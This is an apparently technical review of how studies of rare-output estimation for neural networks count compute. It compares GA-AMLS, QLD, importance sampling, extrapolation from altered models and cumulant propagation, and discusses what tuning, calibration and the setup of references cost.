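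Parulekar and Liu measured the spread of GA-AMLS's errors by repeating it five times on each of 264 targets. For each of ten pairs of distribution and model, they took the standard deviation of the tokens' average errors in log₁₀. These standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 3.1, or factors of 5 to about 1,300. They had added 24 of the targets because GA-AMLS underestimated them badly, which may have raised the top of the range. Even the smallest spread, though, is seven times the sampling error of the pooled run at 10⁻⁸. Repeating GA-AMLS wouldn't narrow the spread much, because variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance.

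The gap is smaller when compute is measured in seconds instead of FLOPs. GA-AMLS spends its time on large matrix multiplications, which the hardware runs quickly, so it performs about seven times as many FLOPs per second as ITGIS does with backward passes included. In the 29 hours that GA-AMLS needs for 256 targets, a program running at ITGIS's pace of 910 inputs per second would process about 95 million inputs, not 2 billion. That gives about one hit at p = 10⁻⁸. A naive run should be faster than ITGIS because it has no backward passes and can use larger batches, but the published times are not enough to work out how much faster. Measured by time, pooled sampling still looks better for tokens at 10⁻⁷ and above, but it is unclear which method is better for rarer ones.

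### How many targets to assume

All of these reversals depend on K, the number of target tokens the evaluator wants to estimate. The break-even formula gives the value of K at which pooling starts to save compute. A naive run shares nearly all its compute across targets and adds almost none for each one. It needs 10/p inputs to expect ten hits on a token of probability p, which gives an error of about 32%. Dividing the compute for those inputs by the compute another method uses for one estimate gives the break-even number of targets.

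| True probability p | Inputs for ten expected hits | Break-even against ITGIS with backward passes | Break-even against GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁶ | 5 targets | Less than 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 51 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁸ | 510 | 13 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁹ | 5,100 | 130 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 51,000 | 1,300 |

The last entry for ITGIS exceeds the vocabulary size, so at p = 10⁻⁹ naive sampling would take more compute than ITGIS at this accuracy, however many target tokens shared its samples. Naive sampling needs no pooling to compete with GA-AMLS on the most common targets. The compute for one GA-AMLS estimate is enough for about 7.6 million forward passes, which would give about 76 hits at p = 10⁻⁵.

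The first argument for a large K is that each published loss in the benchmark is an average over all the targets for a distribution. An evaluator who also wants to survey many rare outputs on one distribution should count the shared compute once and divide it among those outputs. Some applications in other fields also involve many similar calculations. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which requires the same kind of calculation.

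The case for K = 1 is that the problem motivating this research involves one event. In the Alignment Research Center's account, the property to check is the output of a "catastrophe detector", a program that determines whether an action proposed by the model would cause large-scale harm. Nobody needs the probabilities of 256 tokens for their own sake, and Wu and Hilton remark that a filter could easily block any single concerning token. The 256 targets are there to make the average loss less noisy. A method that wins by spreading shared computation over them benefits from a feature of the test that the real problem may lack.

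When the estimates are used in training, as proposed, even thousands of successive estimates also can't share computation. Each update changes the model's activations, so an exact estimate for the updated model needs new forward passes.

However, a safety audit seldom involves only one target. An evaluator who has built an input distribution wide enough to cover deployment would probably use it to look for several kinds of harm. Two targets are enough for QLD to use less compute than ITGIS under either convention. A handful would not be enough for naive sampling at the probabilities that matter most, since even at p = 10⁻⁷ it needs about 500 targets to match the compute of ITGIS.

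K = 1 therefore seems the better default for conclusions about safety, and with K = 1 importance sampling keeps its advantage over naive sampling. Given the full compute of one ITGIS run, naive sampling would get on average two hits at p = 10⁻⁵ and 0.2 at 10⁻⁶. K = 256 is the right figure for conclusions about the benchmark as it stands. A paper can report the shared compute and the compute per target separately, so that readers can put in their own K.

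*Optimize Any Topology* (2025), which trains a model to design mechanical structures, reports a break-even point of about 2.3 million uses but argues against judging the model by it. Generating the training data took 168 days of processor time, but the work ran in parallel, and people without large computers could then use the finished model. Whether work can run in parallel also matters for rare outputs, and a total in FLOPs does not show it. An evaluator can divide a naive run among any number of processors, but the steps within each GA-AMLS estimate must run one after another.

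### When targets cannot share a sample

Costs can be pooled only across targets that share a set of inputs. The benchmark's eight distributions require eight separate naive runs and eight sets of activations for each model, so the 1,951 targets of the two-layer model cannot share one pool, and K in the formula is at most 256. Pooling also fails when every event has its own prompt. In their tests on larger models, Liu and colleagues chose different prompts for each category of harmful behaviour, so samples collected for one category cannot be used for another.

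Even when events share the same inputs, checking the outputs can take as much compute as producing them. On the benchmark, the check takes almost no compute, since the program only has to note which token scored highest. Wu and Hilton suggest "the model writes buggy code" as a more realistic event, with GPT-4 used to classify each output. Each additional event of this kind requires checking every output again. If producing an output takes compute g and checking it for one event takes h, then pooling K events reduces the compute per event and output from g + h to g/K + h. When h equals g, pooling saves at most half the compute, however many events share the sample.

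A sample drawn for one event may also be useless for another. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small language model that writes children's stories, where the rare event was a story with a toxicity score of 5 or more. They compared their own method, Weighted Ensemble, with Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, which sample from a distribution built to favour the event. Weighted Ensemble samples all its text from the original model. It copies unfinished stories that look likely to reach the event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same.

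They then lowered the threshold to 3, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the samples they already had. Twisted SMC's error rose from 7.5% to 61% and LMTailRisk's from 3.2% to 58%. Both estimates were too low because the biased samplers had concentrated on the original event and seldom produced the milder stories that now counted. Four versions of Weighted Ensemble had errors of 1% to 14%. This was an easy test of reuse, since it used a single prompt and the events differed only in one threshold. Two unrelated tokens in the benchmark have much less in common, so samples from an ITGIS run aimed at one would probably be even less useful for estimating the other.

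A single biased sampler can serve many events if it is designed to. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) describes one for problems in electrical power systems. It picks one of J rare events at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and then draws an outcome in which that event happens, so every draw contains a rare event. This can't be applied directly to the benchmark, because those probabilities are the unknowns and there is no direct way to draw inputs that trigger a chosen token. A cruder version might mix the 256 distributions that ITGIS builds and reweight every draw for every target. The targets would then share the forward passes on the final sample, but not the backward passes that build each distribution, because each gradient is computed for one target's logit. Whether such a mixture would estimate the rarest tokens any better is untested.

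## Charging for tuning and calibration

In the original comparison, Wu and Hilton tuned each method's settings before running it and calibrated its outputs afterwards, but left both steps out of the compute budget. Tuning may have taken several times as much compute as the estimates themselves. Calibration relied on reference probabilities that took far more compute than all the methods' estimates combined.

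### What the setup would cost

ITGIS and MHIS each need a temperature. If it is too high, the sampler barely departs from the original distribution and finds few hits. If it is too low, the sampler keeps returning to a few inputs, and the weights on its hits vary too much to give a reliable average. Wu and Hilton chose a temperature for each sampler on each combination of model and distribution by trying nine values on 100 random tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

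That makes 900 tuning runs per sampler, usually for 256 scored runs, or about 3.5 tuning runs per target. Wu and Hilton do not state how many inputs each tuning run used. The table is based on the assumption that each was full length. If they were a tenth as long, the figures in the first two rows would be a tenth as large. One budget here is 65,536 inputs, not counting backward passes.

| Setup work | Inputs for one model and distribution | Extra budgets per target, 256 targets |
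|---|---|---|
| Temperature for ITGIS | 59 million | 3.5 |
| Temperature for MHIS | 88 million | 5.3 |
| Reference values for the tuning tokens (10% error at p = 10⁻⁵) | 10 million | 0.6 |
| Reference values for adjusting the outputs | 4.3 billion | 256 |

QLD and GLD have no temperature to tune, so counting the compute used for tuning increases their compute advantage. At 256 targets on the two-layer model, ITGIS used 7 to 20 times as much compute per target as QLD, and including full-length tuning runs would raise that to about 30 to 90 times.

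For a single target the effect is much larger, because all 900 tuning runs then count toward one estimate. With the same compute, naive Monte Carlo could sample 59 million inputs, or 177 million if backward passes count. At p = 10⁻⁷ that means 6 to 18 expected hits and a relative standard error of 41% to 24%. So for a single target, importance sampling's advantage over naive sampling depends on someone else having already found a good temperature, or on finding one with much less compute.

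Less tuning might well be enough. Trying nine temperatures on ten tokens, with a tenth of the inputs per run, would use only nine full budgets. The chosen temperature would be less reliable, though it is hard to say by how much. An evaluator can also reuse temperatures from earlier work, as Parulekar and Liu did when they reran ITGIS and MHIS with Wu and Hilton's values. But they were using the same models and distributions, and someone with a new model would have less reason to trust the old temperatures.

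### A curve fitted to the reference probabilities

The adjustment to the outputs is a different matter. Before computing the loss, Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with

q = a·xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss against the reference probabilities. They made a separate fit for each method on each model and distribution. To adjust the estimate for one token, they fitted the curve to all the other tokens, so no token's own reference probability went into its adjusted estimate.

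Each of the three numbers corrects a different error. If a method overestimates everything by a factor of 20, setting a to 1/20 removes the error. The exponent c stretches or compresses the estimates on a logarithmic scale, which helps a method that orders the tokens correctly but gets the spread of its estimates wrong. The constant b makes every zero estimate positive, because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero.

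It also turns zeros into a rather good guess. Suppose a method returns zero for some group of tokens, so that all of them receive the estimate b. Their average loss is

mean(p)/b + ln b − mean(ln p) − 1,

which is smallest when b equals mean(p). Apart from the small compromise needed to suit the non-zero estimates, the fit therefore gives each failed token the average true probability of the tokens on which the method failed.

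A hypothetical method shows how much fitting b can lower the loss. Suppose half the targets have probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, where the method is exactly right, and half between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, where it always returns zero, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best b for the failures is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives them an average loss of 0.77. The average loss over all the targets is then about 0.4, far below the 1.48 of the best real method at four layers, even though the hypothetical method returns zero for the entire rarer half.

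Someone without reference probabilities would have to guess b. By the same formula, a guess ten times too high adds 1.4 to the average loss of the failed tokens, and a guess ten times too low adds 6.7. If a sampler returned zero for half its targets, the high guess would add 0.7 to its overall loss, as much as ITGIS's lead over the constant at four layers.

Computing the reference probabilities took 2³² forward passes. Divided among 256 targets, that is 256 times the budget a method had for each estimate. This compute should not be added to each method's total, because anyone who has already run 2³² inputs can read the probabilities off the results and doesn't need ITGIS or QLD.

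Doing the fit with less compute would mean relying on common tokens, because the amount of sampling depends on the rarest token in the fit. A token with p = 10⁻⁹ needs about 10 billion inputs for ten expected hits. Restricting the fit to tokens above 10⁻⁵ would reduce this to about a million. The fitted a and c might still be useful for rarer tokens, but the floor b would not be, since it would reflect the probabilities of common tokens. For QLD, even a and c could mislead, because it overestimates most for the rarest tokens.

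### Scoring the raw outputs

Parulekar and Liu object to the fit on these grounds: it needs the very probabilities that the methods are supposed to estimate. They scored the raw outputs instead, which required a loss that stays finite at zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, with p again the reference probability and q the estimate, is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

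The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive nearly the same penalty. At α = 2, the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily, and with ε = 0 it would be exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The reference probabilities still serve to score the estimates and set ε, but they no longer change any estimate.

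The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

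With the fit, QLD beats both importance samplers in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Without it, QLD beats both in 22 combinations at α = 1.5 and in all 24 at α = 2. At α = 1.5, ITGIS still beats QLD for the one-layer and two-layer models on the "icl" distribution. GA-AMLS has the lowest average at α = 1.5, though only barely at two layers. It falls behind QLD at α = 2 because its errors include more severe underestimates.

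None of these raw outputs is accurate. At one layer and α = 1.5, QLD's loss is what a method would get by overestimating every token's probability by a factor of about 1,300, and GA-AMLS's loss corresponds to a factor of about 110. Removing the fit therefore made QLD less accurate too, though it hurt the importance samplers more.

The scores depend heavily on the penalty for an estimate of zero. At α = 1.5 this penalty is approximately 2√(p/ε) − 4. With Parulekar and Liu's ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², it is about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹, 330 at 10⁻⁷ and 3,400 at 10⁻⁵, so a few zeros among the most probable targets can dominate the average. Parulekar and Liu designed the loss to penalize a given relative error equally at every probability, but they guarantee this only for errors up to a chosen factor, and an estimate of zero is off by more than any factor.

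If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale within each band of reference counts, a method that always returned zero would score roughly 600 at four layers. ITGIS scored 707, which is no better on this loss. Yet after the fit, ITGIS clearly beat the constant on the same model. This is probably because ITGIS often found a few hits with tiny weights, so its estimates were far too low but not zero. The raw loss treats such an estimate almost like a zero, but the fit can stretch it back into the right range, where any information it carries about which tokens are rarer counts toward the score.

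### How much of the reversal comes from the fit

Besides removing the fit, Parulekar and Liu used a different loss, corrected an error in QLD's code and drew their own random targets, so the two sets of results do not isolate the effect of removing the fit.

The shape of the loss is probably not the main cause. Wu and Hilton repeated their comparison using the squared error of the logarithm, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. After they refitted the curve for this loss, both importance samplers still beat QLD on average. The samplers therefore did better than QLD under both symmetric and asymmetric losses when the curve was fitted, and worse under both kinds when it was not.

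The penalty for zeros is harder to dismiss, because the fit and the constant ε both address the same problem. Making ε a hundred times larger would cut the penalty for most zeros at α = 1.5 by a factor of about ten. If zeros make up most of ITGIS's loss at one layer, this change would lower that loss from 225 to the low twenties, below QLD's 67. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that GA-AMLS kept its lead at one and four layers throughout. But the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking among the methods changed at the largest values.

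Correcting the error in QLD's search for the shortest vector also helps QLD in the later comparison, though Parulekar and Liu do not say by how much. To explain the whole reversal at α = 1.5, the error must have made QLD's average loss more than three times as high at one layer and about eight times as high at two and four. At α = 2 and one layer, the factor would have to exceed 10,000. An error in the choice of direction is unlikely to account for gaps this large at every model size, although it could have raised the loss substantially.

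The borrowed temperatures may also have put the samplers at a disadvantage. Wu and Hilton chose them for a benchmark that repaired the outputs before scoring. For raw outputs, a temperature that produces fewer zeros might have been better, even if its weights varied more. Retuning could therefore have improved the samplers' raw scores, but it would have taken another 900 runs per sampler for each combination.

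Scoring one set of outputs with and without the fit, using the corrected QLD, would remove most of this uncertainty. The current evidence is strong that the samplers' published lead over QLD depends on help that a user would not have in practice. It is much weaker evidence of how the samplers would perform if used carefully. An evaluator who gets a zero from ITGIS would not report that the event is impossible, but might report that the search failed or substitute a cautious upper figure. Neither paper scores such answers.

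### Tuning where the truth is cheap

Parulekar and Liu had to tune more than a temperature, because GA-AMLS requires a rule for moving its population of activations and a distribution to use in place of the real activations. They chose both using 100 random tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the range in which Wu and Hilton had tuned the temperatures. Like Wu and Hilton, they used four of the eight input distributions to settle the design before testing it on the other four.

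They partly accounted for compute in these trials by giving a plain random walk 1,500 steps per round and rules that also follow a gradient 750, because each gradient step takes more work. They adopted a random walk with a drift towards typical activations. Even with half the steps, it did better than the best plain random walk, which typically had about twice its loss. A more elaborate rule, which adapts the shape of each step to the activation's position, also beat the plain random walk, but they rejected it because its gain over the rule they adopted did not justify the extra computation.

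Tuning in this range is easier to defend than the output fit because an ordinary user could do it. A naive run of 10 million inputs gives at least 100 expected hits for every token in the range, so the error is at most about 10%, and the same run covers all 100 tokens. It uses about 430 times fewer inputs than were used to compute the benchmark's reference probabilities. Tuning the temperatures of ITGIS and MHIS can be defended in the same way.

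Settings that suit common tokens may not suit rare ones. Parulekar and Liu provide a partial check in a later test on 12 rare tokens from the hexadecimal strings. They varied the tails of the stand-in distribution and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There were 11 with a normal distribution, one with the moderately heavy tails they had adopted, and none with still heavier tails. Tuning on common tokens had already favored rejecting the normal distribution, which typically had five times the loss there, so it gave the right answer on the choice that mattered most. The results for the last two settings differ by only one token, which is too little to tell whether the tuning missed a better value.

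A temperature may not transfer as well between tokens of different probability. A token needs only a small shift in the input distribution to start appearing if its probability is 10⁻⁴, but a much larger one if it is 10⁻⁹, so the best temperature for the first case could be too high for the second. If so, the benchmark would have put ITGIS and MHIS at a disadvantage, and a user who tuned them the same way would have the same problem.

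Tuning GA-AMLS took a lot of compute in total. If the trial runs were otherwise like the final ones, testing one design on 100 tokens for the two-layer model and one distribution took roughly four times the compute of ITGIS's full-length temperature search, counting backward passes. But the chosen design was the same for every model and distribution, so a later user can adopt it without repeating the tuning, provided it suits the new model. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested it beyond these small transformers.

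### Who should pay for setup

Machine learning researchers have already debated this question for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) found in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that published rankings could reverse when researchers searched a different range of settings for each optimizer. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) then argued in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that a fair comparison has to count the work of finding good settings, because an optimizer that is better at its ideal settings can be the worse choice for someone who has to find them. When they counted that work, the widely used Adam came out as the most practical choice, particularly for people who could run only a few trials.

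One argument for leaving setup out is that a benchmark should help establish whether a new method works at all, and a badly chosen temperature would obscure that. The amount of tuning also depends as much on the researcher's thoroughness as on the method's needs. If Wu and Hilton had tried three temperatures instead of nine, setting up ITGIS would appear to take a third of the compute, although the method would be the same. Once somebody publishes good settings, others can use them without repeating the tuning. And any benchmark needs reference probabilities to score its methods, so the compute used to calculate them isn't specific to one method.

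This last argument covers scoring, which compares an answer with the truth after the method has finished, but not the fit, which uses the truth to change the answer. Methods that fail outright benefit most from the fit. Wu and Hilton had a reason to use it, because without some such adjustment the original loss would have been infinite for any method that ever returned zero. But the results then describe each method combined with a correction that nobody could apply to a new model.

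The case for charging rests on the user who has a new model, an input distribution and no reference values for rare events. Such users see the ranking without the conditions under which it was obtained. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, for example, cites Wu and Hilton as finding that importance sampling performed best. The method in that post also has a setup problem. It alters a model so that failures become common, measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the original model. Any user has enough compute for the measurements, but the extrapolation depends on an observed regularity that may not hold in other settings, as the post acknowledges.

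On balance, the compute used for the temperature search should be counted and divided among the targets whenever a new model or distribution requires a new search. The search then adds less per target as the number of targets grows. With full-length runs and backward passes counted, ITGIS would take 23 times as much compute as an already designed GA-AMLS for a single target on the two-layer model, but would take less than GA-AMLS from about 24 targets. A later user can reasonably leave out the compute spent finding settings that carry over unchanged, provided that someone has checked that they do.

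No such adjustment works for the output fit, because anyone with enough compute to do the fit would already know the probabilities being estimated. A benchmark can still report fitted losses to show how much information a method's outputs contain. To show which method a user should choose, it must also report the raw losses, or losses after a correction that the user could make from common events alone.

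## How studies of generated text and of sample-free estimates count compute

On the benchmark, every method runs the same small model, so a count of inputs at least measures one kind of work. The count is a poorer measure of compute when a model generates whole answers, because an evaluator may need a second model to produce or weight each answer and a third to judge it. Two 2026 studies of generated text still measure their savings by the number of answers sampled. Other work from that year estimates a network's average output without running any inputs and measures its budget in FLOPs.

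### Importance sampling with an altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed request. The randomness is in the output, because the model draws each token at random according to its scores. A language model judges which answers are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always chose the top token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

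Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, but they change the model instead of the inputs. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the results mostly agree with naive Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 answers, so they claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

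Computing each importance weight requires the answer's probability under both the original model and the altered version. If one unit of compute is the arithmetic of running one model over one complete answer, a naive sample takes one unit and an importance sample takes two. The first generates the answer and gives its probability under the altered version, and the second runs the original model over the finished text. Counting both units reduces the saving to between 5 and 10 times.

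An evaluator can avoid some of this work by skipping the second run for harmless answers, which add nothing to the estimate whatever their weight. (This doesn't help if the program blends the two models at every token, an option Angell and colleagues allow, because blending needs both models anyway.) The evaluator can also have the original model take over after the first t of an answer's T tokens. The later tokens then have the same probability under both versions and cancel out of the weight, so the answer takes 1 + t/T units. If the handover is early, this keeps nearly all of the published saving.

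The judge works in the method's favour. If judging an answer takes j units, a saving of s in samples becomes

s · (1 + j)/(2 + j).

The judge for harmful requests is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, about a quarter the size of the 8B model. With j = 0.25, a saving of 20 becomes 11, and a judge that uses more compute brings the saving closer to 20. In a separate test of flattery and invented facts, GPT-OSS-120B judged every answer twice, which probably took at least as much compute as generating the answers.

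Setup also uses compute. Making the altered version requires runs on a few hundred example prompts and tests of the candidate alterations, but no training. Angell and colleagues then use 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the handover point. They sample answers under random settings and choose the setting that gives the harmful answers the highest weighted log-probability. Testing a strength takes only one pass per answer, and they can then test the blends and handover points by arithmetic on the stored token probabilities.

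For example, a search that uses 500 answers to each of 31 requests and tries ten strengths would add at most 11 units per answer: one to generate it, nine for the other strengths and one for the original model. The total is about 170,000 units, which is divided among all 313 requests in the fourth row of the table. The last row is for an evaluator with only one request, who would run the search on that request alone, using 5,500 units. All rows compare 500 importance samples with 10,000 naive ones.

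| What the budget includes | Naive sampling, per request | Importance sampling, per request | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10,000 | 500 | 20 times |
| Runs of both models | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Both models and a judge a quarter of their size | 12,500 | 1,125 | 11 times |
| Both models and the search, shared by 313 requests | 10,000 | 1,545 | 6.5 times |
| Both models and the search, for one request | 10,000 | 6,500 | 1.5 times |

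For a single request, the saving nearly disappears unless someone has already chosen the settings. But assuming many targets is easier to justify here than on the token benchmark. Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that a rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who wants to account for this variation needs thousands of estimates. Shared among all 7,725 rewordings, the same search would add only 22 units to each.

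The accuracy behind the claimed saving is harder to determine than the compute. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, a reference run of 10,000 answers produces one harmful answer on average and has a 37% chance of producing none. Angell and colleagues exclude requests with a reference estimate of zero, so the remaining references are on average 58% too high. At 10⁻⁵, about 90% of references would be zero, and the rest would be at least ten times too high. Matching such references with 500 samples is useful evidence that the method finds the right order of magnitude, but it shows little beyond that. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², where naive sampling would need about 200 billion answers to produce one harmful one on average. Nobody has checked those estimates, but if they are right, the saving is enormous.

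The references serve only to score the results. An evaluator with access to the model's weights would have everything the method needs, but would lack the reference probabilities to which Wu and Hilton fitted their curve.

### Thirty times fewer rollouts

The extrapolation method mentioned under setup costs also starts from an altered model. Its developers claim that it matches naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete sampled answers). They tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion weights.

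At every token, the program runs both the original and the altered model and blends their output scores. It starts close to the original and shifts the blend towards the altered model in steps of 5 percentage points, with ten rollouts at each step, until the blended model complies with the harmful request at least half the time. It then works back towards the original with up to 100 rollouts per step, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extends the line to the original model. The budget includes the rollouts from the initial search, which is stricter than the benchmark's treatment of temperatures.

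However, the budget does not include the second model. Two models process every token, so 30 times fewer rollouts means about 15 times fewer forward passes. A simpler version, with 100 rollouts at every step, uses 20 times fewer rollouts and about 10 times fewer forward passes. As before, counting the judge's compute raises these savings. If judging takes as much compute as running one model, the 15-fold saving becomes 20-fold. The budget also leaves out the compute used to make the altered model, though this is small if many requests share it.

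The two methods also match on a narrower measure than the accuracy of their probability estimates. The test used requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts. Each method had to separate the requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts from those that got none. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen request from the first group above one from the second, with ties counting half.

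Naive sampling always gives the second group a score of zero in this test, because the simulated rollouts use the observed rate, which is zero. Naive sampling's AUROC is therefore 1/2 + h/2, where h is the average chance of seeing at least one compliant answer for a request in the first group. An AUROC of 0.9 requires h = 80%. For a request with p = 10⁻⁴, reaching 80% takes about 16,000 naive rollouts, and a thirtieth of that is about 540. The saving is in finding which requests are riskier, because a method that overestimated every probability by a factor of ten would have the same AUROC.

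One reader of the work raised a problem that more rollouts would not solve. Suppose the original model insults users in one way once in 100,000 answers and in another way once in a million, and the alteration makes only the rarer insult common. The line follows the rate of the rarer insult, so the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate.

The developers also report beating importance sampling, whose budget they counted in rollouts too. Counting both budgets this way is roughly fair because both methods use a second model that the budget leaves out. But their importance sampler drew every answer from the fully altered model, with no blending and no search for a better setting, so the result shows that extrapolation beats untuned importance sampling. Angell and colleagues found that a tuned version gave lower error than the untuned alternatives on all five of their models. A comparison with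 tuned importance sampling would have to include the compute used for tuning.

### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without using samples. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) They study multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are simpler than transformers. An MLP repeatedly multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result, where n is called the width. The weights are random and untrained, and each estimate is for one particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

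Cumulant propagation passes a description of the whole distribution of activations through the network. Cumulants are summary statistics. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

1. Start from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each matrix multiplication, compute the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
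3. At each fixed function, approximate the new cumulants with a series and keep only its leading terms.
4. At the last layer, read off the mean.

The highest order tracked, K, determines both the accuracy and the compute. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Tracking means and covariances (K = 2) gives an error proportional to 1/n² and takes as much arithmetic as n forward passes, up to a constant factor. Naive Monte Carlo needs about n² passes to reach the same error, so the advantage grows with the width. Wu and colleagues prove a gain of this size for networks with polynomial activation functions and test it on networks with more common ones.

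Wu and colleagues count FLOPs for both Monte Carlo sampling and their own method, cumulant propagation. Monte Carlo error is easy to relate to compute because the mean squared error of N samples is exactly 1/N of the variance of a single output. They modified the standard counting tool to include operations on individual numbers, which raises the count for cumulant propagation because it uses many of them. They also lower that count by subtracting repeated work, since the tables of cumulants are symmetric and the current program computes many entries more than once. In a wide network, the basic program's matrix multiplications take about 2.6 times as many FLOPs as Wu and colleagues count at third order, and 6.4 times as many at fourth.

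Sharing work among targets reversed rankings on the token benchmark, but it makes no difference here because one forward pass gives a sample of all n outputs and one run of cumulant propagation estimates all n means.

At width 256, the faster versions of the method beat Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they start to do worse than Monte Carlo once K reaches 4. With four layers, the best versions beat Monte Carlo at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The method does poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and tracking more cumulants can then make the estimate worse. If the faster versions repeat as much work as the basic one, adding that work to the count would leave a large gain at two layers but could cancel some of the smaller gains at four.

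Comparing running times instead of FLOPs changes the results more. Wu and colleagues' methods still beat sampling on B200 processors for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often take longer than Monte Carlo. A small share of the FLOPs takes up most of the running time because the program handles them inefficiently. Better code may well fix this, but for now an evaluator can't assume that a 100-fold saving in FLOPs will save any time.

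To test low probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last fixed function in a four-layer network with one that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is a probability. Tracking cumulants up to third order took about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of 1/5,695. At that probability, naive sampling would need about 6.3 million samples for the same accuracy, or about 1,100 times the compute.

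They also tried two ways of extrapolating from 5,695 samples. One fitted a normal distribution, much as GLD does, and the other added the third cumulant. Adding the third cumulant helped, but computing it from the weights gave better estimates than measuring it from samples. This advantage lasted down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

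The results above are for untrained networks. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using either error estimates from cumulant propagation or ordinary samples. At a similar number of FLOPs per step, training on samples was slightly more efficient, possibly because sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic.

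### What counts as matching sampling

The Alignment Research Center wants to extend such results to any network, and its matching sampling principle sets the compute budget for doing so. If sampling runs the network on N inputs, the competing estimator may take as long as N forward passes, up to a constant factor. Its mean squared error must be no more than the variance of one output divided by N.

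The estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of the network's weights. In the main version of the principle, the compute used to find this explanation is not counted. The estimator must give estimates in many randomly chosen contexts, to keep the explanation from simply containing the answer.

An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how much compute the explanation can save. In it, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about three million samples, where direct sampling would need 10¹⁸. Three million is too few for a reliable answer, because with a million samples per condition there is about a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs and the product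 is zero. Checking a hundred million inputs for all three conditions would reduce the error to about 17%, still with a tiny fraction of the compute that direct sampling needs. The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions exist and are independent, and the budget doesn't include the work of finding that out.

A second version of the principle requires an algorithm to find the explanation while the network trains, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The Alignment Research Center considers even doubling the total a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The budget for each estimate still excludes the compute for finding the explanation.

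Counting the compute used to find the explanation would matter most for a single estimate of a fairly common event. Suppose a network trains once on D inputs, with a forward and a backward pass for each, and finding the explanation takes as much compute as training. Naive sampling could use that compute for about 3D forward passes, enough for ten expected hits on an event of probability 3.3/D, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ with a billion training inputs. For events at least that common, an evaluator who needs only one estimate would do as well by sampling. The principle is aimed at rarer events, which training would probably never reveal, and for those the explanation could be worth the compute. An evaluator could also reuse the explanation for many estimates.

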